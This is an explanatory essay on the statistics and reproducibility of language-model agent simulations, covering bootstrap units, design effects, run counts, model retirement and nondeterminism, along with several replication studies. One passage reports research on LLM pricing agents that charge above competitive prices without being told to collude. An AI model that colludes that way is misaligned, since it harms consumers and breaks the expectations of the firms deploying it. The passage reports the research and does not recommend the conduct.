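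To judge whether a small choice matters, it helps to ask whether that choice also exists in what the simulation is meant to represent. In a study of people, moral language and the shape of a social network do, but the JSON format doesn't. If the study is about trading agents, the prompt, the model and the software around them are all part of what is being studied, so a result from a single prompt would describe one trading agent. If thousands of clients will each write their own instructions, a claim about how the model trades needs results from many different wordings.

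## What should be resampled when the agents are language models?

Suppose researchers run a simulation 10 times with 50 language-model agents in each run, and record how often each agent cooperates. The resulting 500 cooperation rates are not independent, because the agents in a run respond to one another, and a few early betrayals can lower cooperation among all 50. If the researchers bootstrap the rates as if they were independent, their confidence interval will be far too narrow. The market replicators avoided a similar mistake by resampling whole mixtures of traders instead of single runs.

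### How 500 agents can be worth 46

Let σ² be the variance of the agents' cooperation rates, and let ρ be the share of that variance due to differences between runs. ρ is also the correlation between two agents in the same run.

The averages of different runs vary for two reasons. Some runs are more cooperative than others, which contributes ρσ². Each run also has only *m* agents, whose individual differences don't cancel out completely, and this contributes (1 − ρ)σ²/*m*. The variance of a run's average is therefore

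ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m* = (σ²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the agents were independent, the variance of the average over *m* agents would be σ²/*m*. The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is called the design effect, and it also applied to market runs that shared a mixture of traders. For *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.2 it is 10.8, so the 500 agents provide as much information about average cooperation as 500 / 10.8, or about 46, independent ones. A 95 percent interval calculated as if the agents were independent is 3.3 times too narrow and contains the true average only about 45 percent of the time.

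Adding agents to each run provides little extra information. Ten runs of 5,000 agents would still provide only as much as 50 independent agents, while 20 runs of 25 would provide as much as 86. Researchers can't always use more runs with fewer agents, however, because a smaller group may behave differently.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents' opinions converge when they talk. Groups of 25 agents, all running on the same small language model, discussed a contested topic such as abortion or immigration for ten rounds. Another model scored the opinion in each reply from −1 to +1. For comparison, the same agents went through the ten rounds alone, seeing only their own earlier replies.

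In 98 of 108 group runs, opinions ended up less varied than when the agents were alone. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents finished at the same extreme. Treating the agents in one of those 21 runs as 25 separate results would count one result 25 times. If every group finished this way, half at one extreme and half at the other, ρ would be 1 and the design effect would be 25.

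ρ can also change during a run. Fadel and colleagues started each discussion with equal numbers of agents on both sides, so the groups' average opinions would have differed little at first. Researchers need to estimate ρ for the outcome and the round they report.

The agents' underlying model can also bias every run in the same way. Even the agents that were alone lost 44 percent of their variance on average, possibly because they drifted towards the opinions the model tends to produce. A bias shared by every run doesn't make the runs differ, so it doesn't appear in ρ, and extra runs with the same model won't expose it.

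Dependence also varies with who can see whom. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, 625 agents play the prisoner's dilemma on a grid where each sees about four neighbours. If an agent's behaviour has a correlation of 0.2 with each of those neighbours and none with any others, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the 625 agents provide as much information as 347 independent ones. If every pair had a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because all the agents read the same news feed, they would provide only as much as five. One run can therefore be quite informative for a large, sparsely connected population, but may not be for an equally large market with a shared order book.

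### What published intervals cover

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a technology forum on Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. They ran 30 simulated months with different seeds and compared them with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum. For each outcome they calculated a 99 percent t-interval across runs, which is the standard interval for an average and widens when there are few results. The interval for average toxicity was 0.135 to 0.151 in the simulation and 0.108 to 0.129 on the real forum.

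That interval covers everything the program leaves to chance, including the agents' personas, the actions available to them and the wording of their replies. It does not cover the researchers' choices, which can affect the results much more. In a separate ten-day version of the simulation, using neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47 percent, whereas the interval from the 30 runs extends only about 6 percent either side of its centre.

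Chiu and colleagues usually ran their job market 10 times, though some experiments used 5 to 25 runs, and they bootstrapped whole runs or markets. Whole runs or markets are the right unit to resample when agents compete, because market shares must add up to 100 percent and one agent can gain share only if others lose it.

One of their tests seems to have used a smaller unit of analysis. Eight versions of an agent competed in 10 markets, with or without instructions to assess their own skills, study their competitors and plan ahead. The researchers recorded 800 market shares, one per agent for every ten-round period, and reported that all three instructions helped, with *p*-values below 0.0001. Assuming the published spreads are standard deviations, the effect of planning reaches that level only if nearly all 800 figures count as independent. But an agent that leads in one period will probably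 still lead in the next. If shares stayed constant throughout each market, there would be only 80 separate results, and the 2.8-percentage-point effect of planning would be 1.3 standard errors. The evidence is probably stronger than that, but weaker than it would be with 800 independent figures.

Fadel and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three models, four topics and three seeds. On average, talking in a group reduced the variance of opinions by 0.212 more than spending ten rounds alone did. Their bootstrap resamples whole combinations and gives a 95 percent interval from 0.166 to 0.260. They warn that this interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because each seed gives every model and topic the same starting opinions and networks.

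Their published results for individual runs make it possible to check this warning. The average effects for the three seeds were 0.24, 0.18 and 0.22. A t-interval based on those three averages runs from 0.14 to 0.28, about one and a half times as wide as the published interval.

*Collective cooperation* reports a single run for most conditions because of computing costs, and bootstraps the agents. The resulting interval reflects how much agents differed within that run. It can't show how much another run would have differed, because one run provides no information about ρ.

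This matters for the study's comparison of personas. On one network, whose links changed every round, the researchers measured how closely round-to-round changes in cooperation followed those of human players. The correlation was 0.36 when agents were described as students, 0.00 when the description gave their gender and 0.16 when it gave both. The researchers concluded that personas made no significant difference to their results. But each persona was run only once, so the differences in correlation could be due to the personas or to chance.

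Fadel and colleagues found that the outcome of one run is often a poor predictor of the next. They ran each combination of model, topic and network with three seeds and sorted the runs into five kinds of outcome, such as consensus or lasting diversity. All three seeds produced the same kind of outcome in only 8 of the 36 combinations.

*Collective cooperation* reports 20 runs for two of its networks, with a cluster bootstrap that first draws runs and then draws agents within each run. The curves showing how agents responded to their neighbours barely changed from run to run, so a single run was probably enough to show their general shape. This doesn't establish that one run is enough for the persona comparison, which used a different and noisier measure.

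The study's intervals also don't account for the choice of model. The researchers picked Llama 4 from nine models because its average cooperation on the grid was closest to the human data, and some of that closeness may have been luck.

| Study | Repetitions | What the interval is based on | Variation it covers | Variation it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašević and colleagues | 30 runs | Runs | Random personas, actions and replies | Model, prompts and settings |
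| Chiu and colleagues | Usually 10 runs; 5 to 25 in some experiments | Runs or markets | Random job listings, job performance and replies | Untested prompts and market rules |
| Fadel and colleagues | 3 seeds per model, topic and network | 36 cells | Differences among the tested cells | Dependence between cells that share a seed; other models |
| *Collective cooperation*, most conditions | 1 run | Agents | Differences between agents in that run | Differences between runs; model and prompt |
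| *Collective cooperation*, repeated checks | 20 runs | Runs, then agents | Differences between runs and between agents | Model and prompt |

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets researchers split a simulation partway through and introduce a policy in only one branch. Because both branches have the same past, much of the irrelevant variation cancels out when researchers compare their outcomes. If the outcomes of paired branches have a correlation of 0.8, researchers need a fifth as many runs as they would with unpaired ones.

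A pair of branches provides one comparison, however many agents it contains. If the model's replies are partly random, two branches would drift apart even without the policy, and researchers can measure that drift only by running several branches without it. Splitting the same run repeatedly shows only what the policy does after one particular history. To generalise beyond that history, researchers need pairs from separately seeded runs, and the bootstrap should resample each pair as a unit.

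### Too few runs for a bootstrap

Resampling the right units doesn't help much if there are only three. Suppose three runs give cooperation rates of 40, 55 and 61 percent. A bootstrap draws three values with replacement, so there are 27 equally likely draws. One is 40, 40, 40 and another is 61, 61, 61, so the lowest and highest possible averages each come up 3.7 percent of the time. A 95 percent percentile interval cuts off only 2.5 percent at each end, so it runs from 40 to 61.

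With three runs, the interval always stretches from the lowest result to the highest. If the results come from a symmetric distribution, each has a 50 percent chance of being above the centre, so all three fall on the same side of it 25 percent of the time. The nominal 95 percent interval therefore contains the centre only 75 percent of the time. The t-interval for the same three rates runs from 25 to 79 percent, which much better reflects how little three runs can show.

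When results are normally distributed, a percentile bootstrap interval meant to contain the true average 95 percent of the time does so roughly 85 percent of the time with five runs, 90 percent with 10 and 94 percent with 30. The interval is too narrow because the bootstrap uses the sample's spread in place of the true spread, which small samples tend to understate. A t-interval corrects for this and contains the true average 95 percent of the time at all three sample sizes, as long as the results are close to normal.

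The bootstrap fails when every run gives the same result. In one version of the naming game, all 20 runs settled on the same name. Every resample of those runs is also unanimous, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, as if no other outcome were possible. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, includes every underlying rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Here it runs from 84 to 100 percent, so the next 100 runs could easily include several exceptions.

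Reinforcement-learning researchers met these problems earlier, because training a program is expensive and many articles reported only a handful of runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and others recommended a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs separately for each task so that every task keeps its weight in the overall score. Gorsane and colleagues' 2022 protocol for multi-agent reinforcement learning includes this method and calls for 10 runs per task. Chiu and colleagues' default of 10 runs, bootstrapped as whole runs, is close to that standard, while the single runs in *Collective cooperation* fall far short.

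Combining many tasks gives the bootstrap more possible averages, so the interval no longer just runs from the lowest result to the highest. But the bootstrap still understates the spread within each task, which makes the interval about 18 percent too narrow with three runs per task, however many tasks there are. The bootstrap also treats the tasks as fixed, so the interval doesn't measure how a method would perform on new ones.

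### Resampling models, prompts and runs

A claim about language models in general has to hold for other models and other wordings of the prompt, as well as other seeds. A nested bootstrap includes all three sources of variation. Suppose researchers test eight models with five wordings each and run every combination 20 times, for a total of 800 runs:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 8 models from the 8, with replacement
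    for each model drawn:
        draw 5 wordings from its 5, with replacement
        for each wording drawn:
            draw 20 runs from its 20, with replacement
            average their outcomes
        average over the wordings drawn
    record the average over the models drawn

interval = the range holding the middle 95% of the recorded averages
```

Resampling should draw whole runs, keeping each run's agents together. Drawing agents separately would create groups that never existed, in which some agents appear twice and others respond to agents that are missing.

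Researchers often give every model the same five wordings. In that case, the program should draw the wordings once per repetition and use that draw for all the models. If one wording encourages cooperation in every model, separate draws for each model would let its effects partly cancel out and make the interval too narrow.

Drawing at every level has the opposite fault of counting some variation twice. Run averages already differ partly by chance because each run has only 50 agents, and drawing agents within runs adds that chance variation again. For 10 runs of 50 agents with a ρ of 0.2, the interval is only about 4 percent too wide, but it would be about 41 percent too wide if the runs did not differ beyond chance. With many models, researchers can avoid the problem by drawing only models and keeping all of each model's results together.

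Resampling models, the top level of the bootstrap, is meaningless when there are only a few. Averaged over all topics, seeds and networks, Fadel and colleagues' groups lost 0.32 more variance than solitary agents with Llama, 0.19 more with Mistral and 0.12 more with Qwen. Bootstrapping these three averages would give an interval from 0.12 to 0.32, which is just their range. The t-interval runs from −0.03 to 0.46, so three models are too few to rule out an average effect of zero across language models in general, although the evidence that talking makes these three converge is strong. Fadel and colleagues claim only that their tests show consistency across the combinations they tried.

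Six models are a reasonable minimum for this kind of generalisation. This is the smallest number of independent results whose range, from lowest to highest, contains the population median at least 95 percent of the time (96.9 percent, compared with 93.75 percent for five). With fewer than six models, it is better to report each one separately and limit the claim to those models.

Counting models can also be misleading, because many of them are related. The nine models in *Collective cooperation* come from four families. Five are versions of Llama, and two of those are modified copies of other models in the list. Researchers also choose models for their price, popularity or convenience, so even a long list isn't a random sample of all language models, and the bootstrap can't correct for that.

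Not every study needs all three levels. A company that wants to know how GPT-5.4 trades with the company's own prompt should resample only the runs. A study whose agents stand in for people should also include variation between models.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on how much the outcome varies between runs. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *h* is the margin of error the researchers can accept, a 95 percent interval needs about (1.96 × *s* / *h*)² runs, and slightly more when the answer is small. Tomašević and colleagues published the standard deviations of their 30 runs, which give these requirements for a forum like theirs:

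| Outcome | Average | Standard deviation between runs | Runs for ±10% | Runs for ±5% | Runs for ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 1.43 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Comments per month | 904 | 46.4 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Average toxicity | 0.1429 | 0.0159 | 8 | 22 | 122 |
| Clustering (how often two of a user's contacts also interact) | 0.017 | 0.005 | 36 | about 135 | about 830 |

Seven runs would be enough to estimate the number of comments within 5 percent, but estimating the network's clustering that precisely would take about 135. A single rule, such as 10 or 30 runs for every study, would require more runs than some outcomes need and too few for others. Researchers can run a small pilot, calculate *s* for each outcome that matters to their claim, and set the number of runs by the most variable one.

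Estimating the proportion of runs that reach a given outcome requires an especially large sample. In the baseline naming game, 7 of 20 runs settled on the name M, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of 18 to 57 percent. At the same confidence level, estimating a rate near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs, and to within five points about 385.

Comparing two conditions takes even more runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent level, researchers need about 17 runs per condition if the difference is one standard deviation, 64 if it is half a standard deviation, and nearly 1,600 if it is a tenth. Tomašević and colleagues, who used the stricter 1 percent level, calculated that with 30 runs and 30 real months they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

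As in the market replication, extra runs of the simulation can't remove the uncertainty in the figures it is compared with. The simulated forum averaged 37.3 daily active users and the real one 32.7. The overlap between their 99 percent intervals is weak evidence of agreement, because the comparison had only a 47 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size. The real figures varied about seven times as much from month to month as the simulated ones did from run to run, so most of the uncertainty comes from the real forum.

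AI-agent studies have so few runs mainly because each run takes so much computation. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues could run the market model 500,000 times for each setting because their traders followed simple rules. Downes and colleagues' 160 runs of the naming game took about 32,000 model calls, or 200 per run. At that rate, 500,000 runs of a single version of the game would take 100 million calls, or nearly four months at ten calls a second.

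Larger groups and longer discussions also require more model calls. In Fadel and colleagues' 144 runs without any attempt to preserve diversity, agents produced about 33,000 replies, and a second model had to score each one.

Few AI-agent studies need close to 500,000 runs. The market replicators were looking for differences of less than 1 percent between two programs, while many reported effects in language models are much larger. A change that moves cooperation by 75 percentage points will be obvious after a few runs of each version.

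For broader claims, it is usually better to use the budget for more models or wordings than for more seeds. In Fadel and colleagues' data, the interval from −0.03 to 0.46 is wide mostly because Llama, Mistral and Qwen differ from one another. A hundred more seeds per model would hardly narrow it, while adding three unrelated models, each run with the original three seeds, could roughly halve its width.

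## Can an AI-agent study be repeated once the model has changed?

Isaac and Ramaswamy could recreate the traders from a lost program because the article gave the equations that set their prices. A language-model trader's behaviour depends instead on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. If the developer keeps the weights private and then withdraws the model, outsiders can't recreate the trader from any description.

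Market modellers can also assume that an agent's rule will stay the same. A zero-intelligence buyer with a value of $2.50 draws its bids from the same range today as it did in 1993. Researchers using a hosted language model have only the company's word that the same model still runs under the same name.

### Retired and updated models

In November 2026, OpenAI's published list of shutdown dates included GPT-5 and o3, due to close on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, due to close on 14 January 2027. The listed version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so other researchers had 16 months to repeat a study that used it. GPT-4.1 is the model that rebuilt Fachada and colleagues' predator-prey simulation in all six attempts. OpenAI gave three months' notice of its retirement, although the company's policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety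 or compliance requires a faster timeline. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown.

Updates are harder to track. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page from August 2026 defines "legacy" models as those that no longer receive updates, which implies that other models may still receive them. Dated names identify models more precisely than names such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", but Downes and colleagues found that even a dated name may not identify the exact build.

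There is little public evidence on how often companies change a model without announcing it. Researchers could look for changes by sending the same prompts every few weeks and comparing the replies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which can reveal a change before it affects the replies.

### Different replies at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different replies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the reply can depend on whether the server processes the prompt alone or with others.

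Servers group requests from many customers into batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the software adds numbers. A different order can slightly change the total, as in the rewritten versions of the Santa Fe stock market. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens have almost equal scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes work at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that the calculation is often perfectly repeatable for a given batch. However, the researcher can't control which batch a request joins.

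Suppose a trader's two most likely bids are $1.90 and $1.91, with nearly equal scores. The load on the provider's server could affect which one it posts. The other traders then read that bid in the order history, so from then on their prompts differ from those in a run where the trader posted the other bid.

Setting a seed does not solve this problem, because a seed fixes the random draws that choose between tokens, while batching changes the tokens' scores. Batching may therefore matter above temperature zero too. The effect can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Atil and others found that accuracy on the same set of tasks could vary by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

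### How consistent agents are

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. Each model did every task ten times at temperature 1, a common default. The software tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

The agents' choice and order of tools scored 0.87 for similarity on average, where 1 means every run used the same tools in the same order. The details they entered, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. Fewer than 5 percent of the final replies matched word for word. Tool-order scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1 mini.

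Tasks with more consistent tool use had a higher success rate, 90 percent compared with 61 percent. Variation in the details agents entered had no clear link to success, probably because many different search terms find the same email. This may not hold in markets, where the detail an agent enters is its price. Yagubyan tested agents working alone, so the study does not show how far one agent's variation spreads through a group.

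### What each remedy preserves

| Remedy | What it preserves | What can still be lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | Access to a named version until it closes | The exact build, identical replies and access after shutdown |
| Open weights | The model itself, as long as somebody keeps a copy | Identical replies, if the software, precision or hardware differs |
| Deterministic inference | Identical replies to identical prompts on the same system | The model, unless somebody also keeps the weights |
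| Stored outputs | The replies the model gave in the original runs | Replies to any new prompt |

Tomašević and colleagues used Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model with open weights, for their 30 forum simulations. Another team can therefore run the forum again without depending on a company to keep the model available. That team would still need to know whether and how the original team rounded the weights, which people often do to save memory. Downes and colleagues' ODD+LLM protocol has an entry for this.

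Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same prompt always produces the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's calculations so that the results no longer depend on how many requests are processed together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-8B then gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, but processed about 61.5 percent less text per second. At that speed, a simulation that normally takes 10 hours would take about 26. Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the loss in speed to about 34 percent, so the same simulation would take about 15 hours. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text the fast way, checking it, and redoing any part that fails the check, so that only users who need identical replies have to wait longer.

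Stored outputs are cheap to keep and remain available after a model is shut down. A replicator can use them to check the parser, recalculate the results, or test a different rule for unreadable replies. But they can't replace the model in a changed simulation, because they don't include replies to new prompts. Researchers may also fail to save outputs while they can. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks for archived outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

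### The levels of agreement, with language models

Numerical identity is possible if the weights are open and inference is deterministic. At temperature zero, each reply then depends only on the prompt. If the original authors also saved the order of turns and any other random draws, an independently written program that produces the same prompts should reproduce the run exactly. This would be a stricter test than replicators of market models can usually apply. It would not work for simulations where the agents act in real time, such as Paliskara and colleagues' shared food order.

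With a hosted model, replicators can hold only the code around the model to this standard, by testing it against saved prompts and replies.

Distributional equivalence becomes harder to test once a model is gone, because nobody can add to the original runs. A mismatch with the published results could also come from either an error in the rebuilt program or a difference between the old model and its replacement. To separate these causes, a replicator can run the original code with the new model. The difference between those runs and the published results shows the effect of changing the model. To test the rebuild, the replicator can then compare the original code with the rebuilt program, both using the new model, over as many runs as the budget allows. This test could still miss an error that mattered only with the old model. For example, if the old model often gave unreadable replies and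 the new one never does, a mistake in the rebuilt program's rule for handling such replies would have no effect.

A relational match between two different models supports a broader claim than a replication does, because it suggests that the relation does not depend on one model's weights. A market result is likewise more general if it holds for several kinds of trader. A mismatch may limit the claim without casting doubt on the original program. For example, Sarangi and colleagues' echo-chamber result still stands for GPT-4o-mini even though it did not hold for Qwen3.5-4B. Agreement can also mislead, because models trained on much of the same text may share biases.

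### Fishing and price-setting

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested whether language models could share a resource without using it up. In one scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and only the most powerful models prevented this.

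Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing scenario with eight of the original models. They used the original code, after fixing outdated components and faulty setup files, and ran each model three times. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in every run, while the other six models exhausted the lake within two months. Every model passed or failed as it had in the original study. They also reproduced the finding that telling agents what would happen if everyone overfished helped several of the weaker models last longer.

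In all three runs, each GPT-4-turbo agent caught an average of exactly 10 tons a month, the most that the lake could sustain. Although this was a rerun rather than a replication, it shows that a group's outcome can be highly repeatable.

Curvo and colleagues then reversed the scenario, so that housemates had to remove harmful rubbish instead of sharing valuable fish. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Of the 11 models they tested in both, three always lasted 12 months with the fish and eight did so with the rubbish. The claim that only the largest models cooperate therefore replicated in the fishery but did not hold in the rubbish version.

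They also found that two models can match in one simulation and differ in another. Groups of only DeepSeek-V3 agents did almost exactly as well as groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents. When the researchers replaced one of the five agents with GPT-4o mini, the DeepSeek groups still lasted 12 months, but the GPT-4-turbo groups averaged only 3.7 months. Anyone choosing a substitute for a withdrawn model should therefore be cautious about relying on a match in a single test.

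OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4-turbo to shut down in October 2026, and the remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down in January 2027. After that, researchers will still be able to repeat the failures of the Llama and Mistral models, whose weights are public, but they will need special access to repeat the successes of the two GPT models.

Research on price-setting has mostly moved on to new questions. Fish and others tested whether language models that set prices for competing firms would charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and others describe their study as the first experiment of its kind. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapted that study's prompts for two GPT-4o agents, with three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt.

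*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) used Fish's prompt and memory structure in a market with four firms run by Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. The models behaved very differently, and a single participant could determine the level or stability of prices. Replacing one retired model could therefore change the result for the whole market. Neither of these later studies is a strict replication, because both changed the agents to investigate something else.

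### Five studies with their instructions changed

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six standards for simulations of human groups. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, remember earlier events, receive no instructions that produce the expected result, and be unaware of what the experiment tests. Researchers should also compare the results with real human data.

The team chose five published studies that had released their code and that broke at least one of these standards. It ran each study's original set-up first and then a corrected version:

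| What the study simulated | What the team changed | Original set-up | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreading among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% believed the story at the end | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Gave agents personalities and made them infer relationships from conversation | 61% of outcomes were "balanced" | 34% were balanced |
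| A message passed along 15 agents | Removed an instruction to pass it on as accurately as possible | The meaning drifted | It drifted faster |
| Agents following a majority | Replaced a stated count of others' answers with a conversation | Agents often switched to the suggested answer | They switched less often |
| A growing network of friends | Hid how many friends each agent had, added personalities and let newcomers talk to every member | A few agents had many friends | The same pattern |

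In the second study, an outcome is balanced if, for example, all three agents are friends, or two friends share an enemy.

The fake-news result is the most damaging to an original study. The researchers had told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs, then treated the resulting behaviour as having emerged from the group. Removing the instruction cut belief in the story by 23 percentage points, and the difference was still 16 points when the prompts were reworded.

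The statistics are weaker than they look, because the 18 runs in each condition used only six news stories. The published test result is also inconsistent, since a *t*-value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom gives a *p*-value below 0.001, but the article reports 0.011.

For the effects reported in these five studies, "weaken" would usually be more accurate than the "often vanish or reverse" in the article's abstract, since a third of agents still believed the fake news and a third of the groups of three still ended in balance. The friendship network pattern still appeared, although the team used 300 agents instead of 2,500. Because every newcomer talks to every existing member, 300 agents require about 45,000 conversations per run, and 2,500 would require more than 3 million.

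These were tests of robustness, but some of the changes also changed the question being studied. People sometimes see a count of others' opinions, as in an online poll, so weaker conformity in a conversation doesn't refute a finding about how agents respond to a count.

Parts of the exercise are already hard to repeat. The fake-news and message-passing tests used two dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI scheduled one to shut down 17 days after the article's September 2026 version and the other six weeks after it. The friends-and-enemies test used Llama 3 70B, which researchers can still download.

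### Did the agents already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned whether the agents in Flint Ashery's naming game had developed a convention themselves. Data leakage means a model's training text already contains the answer to a test. Researchers have published many studies of coordination games, so the models might have been repeating text they were trained on.

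Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 models and asked each one ten times what theory the game resembled, what to do after a successful match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program narrows an agent's list to the matching name after each success, which makes later matches more likely.

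In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that narrowing the list is a standard part of the game. Narrowing it helps two agents agree, but different pairs may settle on different names, which can hold back agreement across the population.

They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every reply was one opponent. A model that acts on this answer and sticks to the first successful name, as it recommends, would make it harder for the population to agree. A memorised ending does not easily explain other results in the original study. Small groups of agents committed to a different name could overturn an established convention, and some populations of Llama 3.1 agents switched names without any such group. Populations also favoured one name even when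 individual agents showed no preference, and the strength and direction of this bias depended on the model.

The reply is persuasive about what happened in the simulation. Knowing that players usually converge doesn't tell an agent which name will win. A model that recognises a game when asked about it also may not use that knowledge while playing.

Barrie and Törnberg have a stronger case against treating the result as evidence about people. The models were trained on text about human conventions, so similar behaviour does not show that a similar process produced it. Neither side could remove that knowledge from the models and rerun the game. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data would not cover later experiments.

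Leakage also makes it harder to repeat a study with a newer model, because the original article may be in the model's training data. Gode and Sunder's zero-intelligence traders don't have this problem because they aren't trained on text. In the audit for *The PIMMUR Principles*, six recent models correctly identified a simulation's purpose in 65.2 percent of cases, compared with 50.8 percent for older models in the pilot review. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the rise may not be entirely due to the models.

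### Does a failed repetition count against the original?

One view is that a different result from a new model does not refute the original study. The new model is a different participant, and the original result may have been correct for the old one. An experimenter who replaced the traders in a market would not expect exactly the same prices. The new model might also recognise the experiment, misread a prompt written for its predecessor, or produce replies that the old parser can't process.

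The opposing view is that many studies claim more than this. If a study uses agents to stand in for people, a result that disappears with the next model probably never described people. Attributing every failed replication to a change of model would also make the original claim untestable once its model is no longer available.

The second view is right about studies that generalise to people or to language models as a whole. If a careful replication of such a study fails with a new model, that is evidence against the general claim, even if the published numbers are accurate. If the claim is only about GPT-4-turbo, results from another model have little bearing on it.

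The naming game shows why authors need to say which claim they are making. When Downes and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents also agreed on a name, which supports the finding that language models can converge. They ran each version only 20 times, too few to confirm the collective bias. Even a larger study that found no bias would not contradict Flint Ashery and colleagues, who say that the bias varies between models. A fair test would begin with the models that originally showed it. Several were versions of Llama, which researchers can still download.
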